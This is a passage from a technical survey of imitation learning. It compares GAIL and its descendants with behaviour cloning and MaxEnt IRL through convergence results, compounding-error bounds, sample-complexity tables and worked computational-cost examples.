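Mescheder and colleagues point to earlier proofs that adversarial training does settle down, at least if it starts near the solution, when the data are spread out enough. The circling occurs when the data fill only a thin slice of the possible states, as they would for an expert who never leaves the centre line. A penalty that pulls the discriminator's slope towards zero acts like friction and turns the circle into an inward spiral. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that the same circling occurs with a newer GAN objective and that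 the same penalty corrects it.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, modelled GAIL's training with differential equations and proved that, with an entropy bonus, it cannot come to rest at an exact match with the expert, because the bonus keeps pulling the policy towards more even choices. In the commuter example, an entropy weight of 0.1 moves the resting point from 70% highway to about 67%. The problem disappears when the weight is zero, as it was in all but one of Ho and Ermon's tasks. Even then, a policy that starts elsewhere may not converge to the resting point. Luo and colleagues added a term that pulls the discriminator towards 0.5, which reduced the oscillation and sped up training in simulated robot tasks. Their stability proof covers only a simplified problem with one time step.

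Stable training doesn't prove good imitation either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, trained GAIL and froze the discriminator from time to time. The discriminator's loss stayed near 0.68, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, and its accuracy was 55–60%, but the policy played badly. A discriminator may do little better than guessing because the learner matches the expert, or because the discriminator is too weak to find the differences. This one had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is true but wasn't enough to teach the policy to play well.

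### What the main descendants change

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changes the structure of the discriminator in order to recover a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the form

D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

π is already known, so only f has to be learned. In the commuter example, the best f is log 0.7 for the highway and log 0.3 for the side street, regardless of the learner's current policy. The gap between them is 0.847, which matches the MaxEnt IRL penalty of 0.212 per minute over four minutes. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. That reward still becomes equal for both routes when the learner matches the expert, but the gap in f remains.

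In longer tasks, f mixes the reward for an action with the value of the state it leads to. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g represents the reward, h represents the value of each state, and γ discounts later rewards. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the reward depends only on the state, and some technical conditions hold. They also tested whether g still works after the environment changes.

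GAIL discards its trajectories after each round. In discriminator-actor-critic, Kostrikov and colleagues instead keep them in a buffer, train both the discriminator and the policy on samples from it, and recompute each reward with the latest discriminator. This cut the interaction with the environment needed by a factor of about 10 on average. Blondé and Kalousis (2019) independently arrived at a similar design in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*.

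Reusing old samples has a theoretical drawback, since the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of trips from a 50/50 learner and a 70/30 learner. The mixture is 60/40, so the highway still gets a higher reward (0.77 against 0.56) even though the current policy already matches the expert. Weighting the old samples would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found the method still worked well.

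Wasserstein versions use a different measure of distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions. When the learner never visits the expert's states, a good discriminator gives D close to 0 for everything the learner does. Cars twenty centimetres and two metres off the expert's line then both receive almost no reward, and the reward does not show which is better. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes them because it is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues show that it follows from the same duality if rewards may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between state-action pairs. Such a reward can rise towards the expert's states even from far away. Li and colleagues had already used this distance in their 2017 method InfoGAIL, according to *Risk-Sensitive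 Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018).

These versions depend on how the distance between states is measured. Two cars on opposite sides of a motorway barrier are only a few metres apart, but one may have to drive for miles to reach the other. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for using straight-line distance. They instead use random movements to learn a distance that reflects which states can be reached from which. Training is still a game between the policy and the discriminator, whichever distance is used. Mescheder and colleagues found that Wasserstein GANs can also circle without ever converging if the discriminator gets only a fixed number of updates per round.

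IQ-Learn, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, introduced, replaces the two competing networks with one. In the backward pass of MaxEnt IRL, a reward determines the action values Q, and these determine the policy. Garg and colleagues run the first of these steps in reverse:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

A single Q-function therefore defines both a policy and a reward. The program can estimate the sum from recorded next states, so it needs no model of the environment. The search for a reward and a policy becomes a single maximisation over Q, with one peak if Q can be any function.

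IQ-Learn can also train on demonstrations alone. The common version then maximises the average of log π(a | s) − r² / 4α over the expert's data, where r is the implied reward and α sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The first term is the objective of behaviour cloning, so the method is behaviour cloning plus this penalty, which is the only term that uses the next state.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn because adversarial training was unstable. But IQ-Learn has not replaced adversarial methods, and Chirra and colleagues describe its results as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better. IQ-Learn's single maximisation also requires a sum over all possible actions, which is impossible for continuous actions such as steering angles. For those, Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate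 the policy that Q implies, and the two networks again take turns updating.

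## What proofs say about compounding error

A cloned policy that picks the wrong action once in a thousand decisions would look almost perfect on held-out demonstrations, but how well it performs when deployed depends on what happens after the wrong action. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell analysed the pessimistic case, where the learner never returns to familiar states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument.

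Suppose each step on the expert's course earns one point, and the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step. Its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it earns nothing from then on, it loses H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to H

For ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.9 points at a horizon of 100 and 18.8 at a horizon of 200. Doubling the horizon almost quadruples the loss, because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more points left to lose after it. The loss grows roughly in proportion to εH² until it nears its ceiling of H. On the twenty-minute drive with 12,000 decisions, on average the first mistake comes after about 1,000 steps and the learner loses about 11,000 points.

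Now suppose the learner recovers one step after each mistake. The expected loss is then εH, or 0.1 points at a horizon of 100, 0.2 at 200 and 12 for the whole drive. Mistakes are as frequent as before, so the earlier quadratic growth comes entirely from the failure to recover.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the corresponding bounds for cloning and DAgger, where an expert labels the states that the learner visits. Cloning loses at most εH², and DAgger loses at most uεH, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Theorists call this property recoverability. A swerve on an empty road leads to only a moment of bad driving, so u is small. On a cliff road, a swerve can ruin the rest of the trip, so u is close to H and DAgger's bound is also quadratic in H.

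The two bounds also define ε differently. For cloning, it is the error rate in the states the expert visited, and for DAgger it is the error rate in the states the learner visits. Most of the disagreement in this literature arises because different theorems hold different errors fixed.

### Rare states and the value of a model

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case when a problem has a finite number of states, S, and the right action in one state gives no hint about any other and may change from step to step. With n demonstrations, every method loses at least about SH²/n on some problem of this kind. This remains true if the learner can spend n runs in the environment and ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. Cloning achieves this limit up to a constant factor if the expert is deterministic and up to a logarithmic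 factor if not, so DAgger has no worst-case advantage over cloning here.

The proof relies on states so rare that they never come up in n runs. In such a state, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where its own actions lead, so it has to guess, and the problem is constructed so that it can't recover from a wrong guess. DAgger's better bound still holds because it applies to tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

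An environment model helps with the rare states. Rajaraman and colleagues propose MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations. In other states, it uses the known transition probabilities to choose actions that bring its visits close to the expert's. With a deterministic expert, it loses at most about the smaller of SH^(3/2)/n and H√(S/n). Doubling the horizon multiplies the first expression by 2.8 and the second by only 2, but halving the second takes four times as many demonstrations. Even with a model, no method can do better than about SH/n, and the paper proves no gain from having a model when the expert acts randomly. MaxEnt IRL also uses an environment model, but it is a different algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show that it gets the same benefit.

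Rajaraman and colleagues also found a weakness in the standard example of quadratic growth. Ross and Bagnell assume that their learner makes mistakes with probability ε, but a policy cloned from one demonstration of the same problem makes none.

### The linear bound for GAIL

In 2020 Xu, Li and Yu, in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared cloning with GAIL directly. They used tasks without a fixed end, where the effective horizon is L = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Apart from constants, their bounds are

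cloning: loss ≤ L² √(error in actions)

GAIL: loss ≤ L √(error in visits)

The error in actions is the divergence between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. The error in visits is the divergence between their occupancy measures. A three-state example shows that the L² growth can occur. The first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of +1 forever or to one that gives −1 forever. That decision makes up only 1/L of the expert's discounted visits, so a serious error there hardly changes the average divergence but lowers the return by about 2L.

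A bound that is linear in the horizon does not prove that GAIL drifts less than cloning, because the loss can still be quadratic when the error in visits also grows with the horizon. In the earlier example, the learner that loses 4.9 of its 100 steps spends 4.9% of its time in states the expert never visits. At a horizon of 200, that share almost doubles to 9.4%. Multiplying each share by its horizon gives 4.9 and 18.8 points, which are exactly the losses from before.

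The GAIL bound comes close to restating that if a learner visits each state and action as often as the expert, it earns the same reward. The bound does not establish whether adversarial training will reduce the error in visits, and Xu and colleagues say that the result does not make GAIL better overall. GAIL's one advantage in this comparison is that it trains on the quantity that determines the loss in reward, while cloning trains on a quantity that can stay small as that loss grows.

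Cloning's bound shrinks faster than GAIL's as the amount of data grows. With m recorded state-action pairs from a deterministic expert whose policy the learner can represent, cloning's bound scales as L²/m, while GAIL's scales as L/√m, plus terms for imperfect training. Up to constants, cloning has the smaller bound once m exceeds L². For L = 100, that is 10,000 pairs, or a hundred runs of a hundred steps.

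The GAIL bound also requires that the true reward be a combination of functions the discriminator can represent. A discriminator that could output only constants could not distinguish any learner from the expert. A richer discriminator is more likely to meet the requirement but takes more data to train.

### Log loss and a shared policy

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning as most people practise it can do much better. Their first result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that training minimises log loss, and that the learner's class of K candidate policies contains the expert's policy (realizability). Let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn. With n demonstrations, cloning then loses at most

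8R log(2K/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear. If each step can earn a point, then R = H and the loss grows linearly. If the only reward is one point for arriving, the bound stays the same however long the trip takes.

For example, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 12,000. Nobody can usefully count the policies a neural network can represent, so bounds for networks use other measures of complexity instead of log K.

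The proof bounds the probability ρ that a run includes at least one step where the learner and the expert would act differently. Up to the first such step, both have taken the same actions and so face the same states, which means ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions. Training on the expert's runs therefore controls the learner's chance of ever acting differently from the expert, and the shift from the expert's states to the learner's adds no further error. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. Since minimising log loss also maximises the likelihood of the recorded trajectories, standard theorems about maximum likelihood keep ρ below a constant times log K / n.

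This result is consistent with the earlier jump from 4.9 to 18.8 points, which assumed that the error rate per step stayed at 0.001 while the horizon doubled. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations fixed, and a demonstration twice as long contains twice as many decisions to learn from. If the error rate halves to 0.0005, the same formula gives a loss of 9.7 points at a horizon of 200, about double the 4.9 points at 100. The old argument correctly describes the loss for a given error rate but is a poor guide to how that rate changes with the length of the task.

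The gain depends on using the same policy at every step, as is normal with a neural network. If each step has a separate policy, log K grows with the horizon and the quadratic bound returns, which agrees with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues. DAgger can then help, because its bound replaces R with the reward lost by one wrong action.

With a shared policy, expert queries offer no general improvement. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every method loses at least about H/n, even if it can query the expert and each mistake loses at most one point. Queries can still help in particular cases. In another of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to learn, but a simple second action corrects any error in it. DAgger learns the correction in a few runs, while a method limited to recordings has to learn the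 hard first action. Each run has only two steps, so the benefit is unrelated to the horizon.

Experts who act randomly are harder to copy. The main part of the bound becomes √(σ² log K / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change the expected reward. For the commuter whose two routes take 10 and 14 minutes, σ is about 1.8 minutes. Halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

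Since σ can be as large as R, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can again grow with H² when every step earns reward. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even if it can query the expert. The growth is linear in H if no single action changes the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

They tested the theory on runs of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were trained networks with the randomness switched off, and the learners had the same architecture, so realizability was a safe assumption. The researchers also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every horizon. As the horizon grew, the loss stayed flat on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

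In the other two tasks, the loss rose with the horizon. It rose a little in a simple car game and clearly in a text task where a small language model has to close brackets in the right order. The paper's introduction, however, describes the text results as largely independent of the horizon. Foster and colleagues explain the rise by saying that longer strings require a more complex policy, and they cite growth in the size of the expert network's weights as evidence. That is plausible, but weight size is a rough proxy for complexity, and a horizon-free bound is less useful for tasks that need a more complex policy as they get longer.

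### How many demonstrations each method needs

Adversarial imitation replaces the search for a policy with a search for a reward, which can be a much smaller problem. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compare the demonstrations each approach requires in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, updates a reward adversarially and learns an environment model from its own runs, so it needs interaction as well as demonstrations.

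In the table, K is the number of candidate policies, W is the number of candidate rewards, and Δ is the acceptable loss when the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The entries leave out constants, lower-order terms and a term for imperfect optimisation.

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log K / Δ | log W / Δ |
| Deterministic | Random | log K / Δ | σ² log W / Δ² |
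| Random | Either | σ² log K / Δ² | σ² log W / Δ² |

The second row is the most relevant in practice. For cloning, σ² counts only variation from the expert's choices, so it is zero when the expert is deterministic. For adversarial imitation, σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward, which also includes randomness in the environment.

If a driver always keeps two seconds behind the car in front, a learner can pick up this rule from a few examples, however chaotic the traffic is. But adversarial imitation has to match how often the driver visits each state on average. Those visits vary with the traffic from day to day, so estimating the average takes more drives.

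With Δ = 0.01 and σ² at its maximum of 0.25, cloning needs about 100 log K demonstrations and adversarial imitation about 2,500 log W. Adversarial imitation therefore needs fewer demonstrations only if log W is less than a twenty-fifth of log K. That could happen when an expert plans elaborate routes to serve a goal with a few unknown weights. If there is only one candidate reward, the goal is already known, and ordinary reinforcement learning can be used without demonstrations.

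The same logic should help MaxEnt IRL when its features are few and well chosen. Xu and colleagues cite a result for Abbeel and Ng's method, which also matches average features. The number of demonstrations that method needs grows roughly with the number of features and does not depend on the size of the policy class.

Li and colleagues seem to overstate the difference in the second row when they call it fundamental. MIMIC-MD also partly matches the expert's visits, yet the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/Δ for deterministic experts, because it copies actions wherever it can. The slower rate may apply only to methods that do nothing but match visits. The table also compares upper bounds, and nobody has proved that cloning must depend on log K, or adversarial imitation on log W, as they do in these bounds.

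Li and colleagues gave each method 64 demonstrations of three simulated walking and hopping tasks and averaged the scores over three training runs. On Humanoid, the hardest task, the expert scored 5,885, MB-AIL 5,816, GAIL 1,614 and cloning 343. On Hopper, cloning scored 2,857 and MB-AIL 3,451. On Humanoid, the gap between the two adversarial methods was much larger than the gap between GAIL and cloning, so adversarial training alone does not explain the result. All three tasks also have continuous actions, to which the reassuring theorem about cloning does not apply.

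### Continuous actions

The log-loss proof counts the runs in which the learner ever acts differently from the expert. When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, that is every run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which n training examples reduce the average error to 1/n, but the learner's output still almost never equals the expert's exactly, so by the proof's measure the learner fails on every run.

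What matters for steering is whether small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially under conditions that look harmless:

- The expert is deterministic and smooth, so similar states lead to similar actions.
- The environment is deterministic, smooth and stable, both when left alone and under the expert's control. The effect of any small push fades exponentially.
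- The learner does not know how the environment responds to actions, and it cannot practise.
- The learned policy is smooth, depends only on the present state, and either adds no randomness or adds the same randomness in every state.

They construct problems that meet these conditions, where a learner can reach a small error e on the expert's states, but its loss when it acts on its own is at least a constant times 1.05^H × e, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at a horizon of H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200.

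A simplified version of the argument shows why the error grows. Suppose that any deviation from the expert's path grows by 5% per step if uncorrected, and that the learner does not know whether the deviation stays on the same side of the path or switches sides at each step. Steering that cancels the deviation if it stays on the same side will more than double it at every step if it switches. No fixed proportional correction stops the growth in both cases, and the demonstrations do not show which case applies because the expert never deviates.

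The theorem's proof constructs two possible environments in which deviations fade if the learner does nothing. But doing nothing imitates the expert poorly, and if the learner copies the expert in the directions the demonstrations cover, another direction becomes unstable in one of the two environments.

The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without interaction. A known environment model removes the difficulty in principle, since the learner can choose only policies that keep the system stable. Methods that practise in the environment also fall outside the theorem, because they can learn how the environment responds to deviations. For continuous control, this exemption is a better argument for GAIL than the linear bound.

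If the environment is unstable when left alone, the factor by which error grows can reach 2^H, where H is the horizon. No algorithm or type of policy can avoid this using demonstrations alone, provided the state has enough dimensions. But when the expert's runs are spread widely and smoothly around the usual path, the loss from plain cloning grows only polynomially with the horizon, because the demonstrations already contain small deviations and the expert's responses to them.

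Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable construction. The cloned policy's held-out error fell during training while its performance got worse. Random actions did better than any learned policy, because the system damped their effects and nothing fed the errors back. The construction is deliberately extreme. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but Foster and colleagues found that the loss there stayed flat from 50 to 500 steps. Their theorem does not explain that result, and the exponential bound does not describe it.

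### Action chunking and deliberate noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved when and why action chunking and exploratory data collection reduce compounding error in behaviour cloning (*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*). Robot engineers were already using both techniques.

Under action chunking, the policy observes the environment once, predicts several actions and carries them all out before observing it again. In a stable environment, the effects of an error fade while the chunk runs, whereas a flawed policy that corrects itself at every step can keep amplifying the error. Zhang and colleagues show that with long enough chunks, which can still be quite short, the error over a whole run stays within a constant factor of the training error, regardless of the horizon. The proof assumes that the learned policy would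 be stable in some imagined environment, which training does not guarantee.

Many robot arms come close to meeting the stability condition because a low-level controller steadily moves the arm to whatever position the policy commands. On a simulated task where an arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate considerably, while predicting long sequences mattered much less. Chunking ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

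Unstable environments require different data. Zhang and colleagues add small random pushes to the expert's commands in half of the runs but record the commands the expert intended, so the demonstrations show how the expert gets back on course. If the expert's control is stable and the functions involved are smooth, the error grows at most linearly with the horizon. The pushes mainly move the system in the directions where errors grow fastest, so they don't have to cover every possible state.

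On HalfCheetah this worked about as well as methods like DAgger, with all the data collected in one go. Training on the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. The technique can't be used with only an archive of ordinary recordings, and few people would want a machine to disturb the steering in real traffic.

### Experts the learner cannot copy

Most of these guarantees assume realizability, which often fails in practice. A human driver checks mirrors that the learner's camera may not cover, and a robot cannot move exactly like the person who demonstrates for it. More demonstrations don't fix this, because even the best policy available to the learner has some error.

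The cloning bound depends on the horizon again if the best available policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step. Foster and colleagues note that basic cloning can then lose on the order of RHε, where R is the maximum total reward and H is the horizon. This is quadratic in H when every step earns reward. They recover a horizon-free bound for log loss only by measuring the mismatch over whole trajectories, so the error term may already include the effect of a long run.

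Practice in the environment can't, in general, improve on this efficiently. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem showing that, for some problems, the number of runs or expert queries can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert will score any action on request.

If computation is no concern, a limited number of demonstrations can be enough for a bound that is linear in the effective horizon. The algorithm STILE achieves this by holding a tournament between all candidate policies, which takes about 500 billion pairings for a million candidates. The bound also depends on how far the best candidate's visits are from the expert's, so it has the same limitation as the linear bound for GAIL.

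Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, is a form of adversarial imitation that starts its practice runs from recorded states, mainly the expert's. With unlimited expert data, its loss is at most about

H e₁ + H² e₂ + H √(log W / k)

after k rounds of training. Here e₁ measures what the limits of the policy class cost. It is the improvement that an unrestricted policy could make on the current one in the expert's states, minus the improvement that the best policy in the class could make, for the least favourable policy and reward. If e₁ stays below a constant, the first term is linear in the horizon. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this condition reward-agnostic policy completeness. It asks only that the learner have some good way to improve, which need not be the expert's way. A driver without mirrors could meet it by changing lanes less often.

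In the worst case, e₁ is as large as H and the loss is still quadratic. The second term contains H², but more computation may reduce e₂, the error left by reinforcement learning. The guarantee also requires the learner to be able to start from states in the middle of a demonstration, which is easy in many simulators but difficult on a real motorway. Even so, the theoretical case for adversarial imitation over cloning is strongest in this setting, because extra recordings would not remove cloning's error.

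### Three regimes, and how to tell them apart

Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. They assume unlimited demonstrations, which isolates errors that more data cannot remove.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so cloning drives its error to zero and leaves none to compound. More data and a larger network are then the right response, and an adversarial method would add work for little benefit.

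In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert, and its errors take it to states that the expert never visits. Cloning can lose on the order of εH², and Spencer and colleagues conclude that only an expert who answers queries during training can prevent this. The later result on policy completeness suggests that this conclusion is too strong, since practice with a learned reward can sometimes be enough. DAgger is still the safer choice if an expert is available.

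Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the "Goldilocks" regime. The learner cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the learner reaches, if only rarely. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning loses at most about CuεH, where u is again the cost of one wrong action. This bound grows linearly with the horizon H, but C can be very large. Given a simulator, a learner can measure how its visits differ from the expert's and correct for the difference, which removes C from the bound. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms that do this without further expert queries. The regime therefore favours methods that combine fixed demonstrations with practice, such as GAIL, at least if their training succeeds.

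Their driving example of this failure is a car that learns to keep braking. At ten decisions a second, a driver who changes pedals every ten seconds repeats the previous action 99% of the time. A network that can see its own last action may learn to repeat it. Its error rate is then only 1%, but the errors fall at the moments when the driver would have changed pedals. Once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. This failure doesn't show up in the average error rate, or in a bound that depends only on that average.

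Worst-case bounds can also be far above the typical error, as the falling loss on BeamRider shows. The theorems assume that the environment stays the same between demonstration and deployment, so none of them applies to external distribution shift.

Even a familiar task can be hard to assign to a regime. Spencer and colleagues argue that the standard simulator benchmarks, including those Ho and Ermon used for GAIL, all belong to the easy regime, and report that plain cloning solves them. But Li and colleagues found that cloning failed badly on Humanoid. Differences in the network, the training or the data could explain the discrepancy, and the bounds are compatible with both results.

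## What the methods cost by calculation

Besides demonstrations, a project needs environment steps (the decisions the learner makes while practising), computation, and tuning, meaning the engineers' time and trial runs needed to get training to work. The three methods use very different amounts of these four resources.

| Method | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Arithmetic | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
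| Behaviour cloning | More, if the policy is complex | None | Grows with data and network size | Light |
| Exact MaxEnt IRL | Few, if the features are good | None, but needs a model | Grows with the number of states | Light, apart from choosing features |
| Adversarial imitation | Few, if the reward is simple | Often millions | Grows with steps taken and network size | Heavy |

Training can require far more simulated experience than demonstration data. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk from a single seven-second recording. Each method they compared, including an adversarial one, took 50 million environment steps. At the robot's 50 decisions a second, that is more than eleven days of simulated time.

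### Counting the operations

For a city simplified to a grid of 10,000 squares, with four possible moves and trips of 200 steps, the backward pass of MaxEnt IRL computes a value for every combination of square, move and step, which takes 10,000 × 4 × 200 = 8 million updates. The forward pass takes about as many, so each gradient step takes about 16 million updates and 500 gradient steps take about 8 billion. A laptop that performs 100 million updates a second would finish in about 80 seconds.

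This assumes that each move leads to only a few squares. If a move could lead anywhere, each update would sum over 10,000 possible next states, and one backward pass would take 80 billion operations. Snoswell and colleagues give the general operation count of their basic exact algorithm as S²AL², for S states, A actions and a longest demonstration of L steps. One factor of L arises because trips of different lengths need separate backward passes. Snoswell and colleagues remove it by adding a dummy state where finished trips stay, with zero reward, until the longest one ends. With L = 200, this reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 200.

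No such trick makes the method practical on a robot. The state of Walker2d, the simulated two-legged figure, is usually described by 17 numbers. Dividing each into ten bins, which is coarse for a joint angle, gives 10¹⁷ states. At a billion updates a second, updating every state once would take about three years, and doing so for four actions over 200 steps would take about 2,500 years. Storing one four-byte value per state would fill 400 petabytes. Halving the width of the bins multiplies the number of states, and therefore the time and storage, by 131,072. Exact passes remain practical for road maps, where each junction has few exits, and for special cases such as the helicopter with quadratic costs, where a formula gives the values.

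The computation needed to train a policy by behaviour cloning depends on how complicated the expert's behaviour is, not on the number of possible states. A more varied task needs more data and perhaps a larger network. Training a standard network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each example in each pass through the data. With 100,000 parameters, 64,000 recorded state-action pairs and 100 passes, the total is about 4 trillion operations, or about 40 seconds at 100 billion a second.

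A large state space can also increase the number of demonstrations needed. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, any reliable method for inferring the rewards of an unknown optimal expert needs at least as many expert samples as there are states. It considers an expert who takes the same action in every state, except possibly one. A learner can't rule out an exception in a state where it hasn't seen the expert act. Replacing the table of states with a neural network helps only if similar states call for similar actions.

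### The exploration problem

Adversarial methods and sampled versions of MaxEnt IRL have no usable table of transition probabilities, so they have to learn by trial and error. They therefore face the same exploration problem as reinforcement learning, in which a learner can't come to prefer a good outcome until it has reached one.

Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions, turns left or right at each, and never reaches the same place by two routes. There are 2²⁰ possible destinations, or about a million. If the current reward is nonzero at only one of them, a learner that turns at random needs about a million trips on average to find it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the standard forms of inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of A^H interactions, for A actions and a horizon of H, to get within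 half of the best possible reward. Each change in the learned reward can also change which destination is rewarded and restart the search. The demonstrations include the route to the expert's destination, but the standard algorithms use them only to train the reward.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that GAIL's small policy updates don't avoid the hard search, because GAIL still has to solve it at least once. Their argument works when rewards appear only at the ends of routes, but GAIL's discriminator scores every turn. If the expert always turns left at the first junction and the learner does so half the time, the best discriminator gives the left turn D = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and the right turn 0. The learner can learn that turn after a few trips, then the next one, and so on. Exponential search time is therefore a poor forecast for GAIL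 on this road. The discriminator's scores are useful only while the learner keeps meeting the expert's states, and Ren and colleagues found that the existing interactive methods they tested earned no reward in large simulated mazes.

Exact MaxEnt IRL has no exploration problem, because its model already contains the result of every action. But it has to sweep every state, which can take a lot of arithmetic. The branching road has about two million states, while the grid has only 10,000 because its routes keep rejoining.

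### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by changing where practice begins. Their algorithm MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) trains a separate policy for each decision and works backwards:

1. Place the learner in states where the expert made the last decision, and let it try random actions.
2. Choose the policy for that decision whose results are hardest to tell from the expert's under any candidate reward.
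3. Move one decision earlier, place the learner in the expert's states there, let it try random actions, and finish each run with the policies already trained.
4. Repeat until the first decision has a policy.

The learner works backwards from the last of the 20 junctions and has only two turns to try at each, since the policy for the later junctions is ready. Forty trials could be enough, compared with a million. A second algorithm, NRMM, trains one policy for all decisions by starting its runs at random points in the demonstrations.

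The guaranteed saving is smaller, because the guarantee has to allow for noise. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, MMDP needs H³A²/ε² interactions to train each of its H policies to an error of ε, and the final loss can reach εH². If each step can earn one point, keeping the loss within a tenth of the maximum return, H, requires ε = 0.1/H and a total of 100H⁶A² interactions. With two actions, this total is larger than 2^H until the horizon passes about 40. At a horizon of 100, it is 4 × 10¹⁴, while 2^H is about 10³⁰.

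The resets lead to the H² in the loss, because a learner that practises only from the expert's states can make an early mistake in use and reach a state where it has never practised. Swamy and colleagues proved that MMDP and NRMM cannot avoid this in the worst case, so the bounds for both methods take the same form as the older one for cloning, which needs no environment.

Practice can still help, because it takes the learner's later mistakes into account. Suppose a three-lane road earns one point per step in the left and middle lanes and nothing in the right lane. The expert always stays in the middle. The learner's second-step policy drifts one lane to the right 10% of the time, and all its later policies go straight. A cloned first-step policy stays in the middle, so the learner loses about 10 points on average over 100 steps. MMDP tries out the first step with the flawed second-step policy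 already in place, so it can find that moving left first makes the drift harmless.

For practical use, Swamy and colleagues proposed FILTER, which starts some runs from the expert's states and the rest in the normal way. The loss is at most the smaller of two bounds. The first grows with the square of the horizon and depends on errors in the expert's states, while the second grows linearly with the horizon and depends on errors in complete runs. They could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small. In their tests, an even mixture worked best for walking robots, while starting every run from an expert state worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder.

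### A model, a simulator and a simulator with resets

Resets add a third kind of access to the two that the comparison began with, an environment model and environment interaction.

| Access | What the learner can do | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model | Look up the probability of every next state | Exact MaxEnt IRL, MIMIC-MD, STILE |
| Simulator or real runs | Begin at the normal start and act | GAIL and its usual descendants |
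| Resettable simulator | Begin in any chosen state and act | MMDP, NRMM, FILTER, GUITAR |

A model is the most powerful of the three, since a program can sample from its probabilities and use it as a resettable simulator. For a robot with 10¹⁷ states, a simulator can't in practice be turned into a model, because nobody could sample each state often enough to fill in the table of probabilities. According to *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), resetting to a moment from a demonstration means reproducing hidden quantities such as joint velocities, which is often infeasible on real hardware. The demonstrations must also contain those quantities, which a video of someone walking does not.

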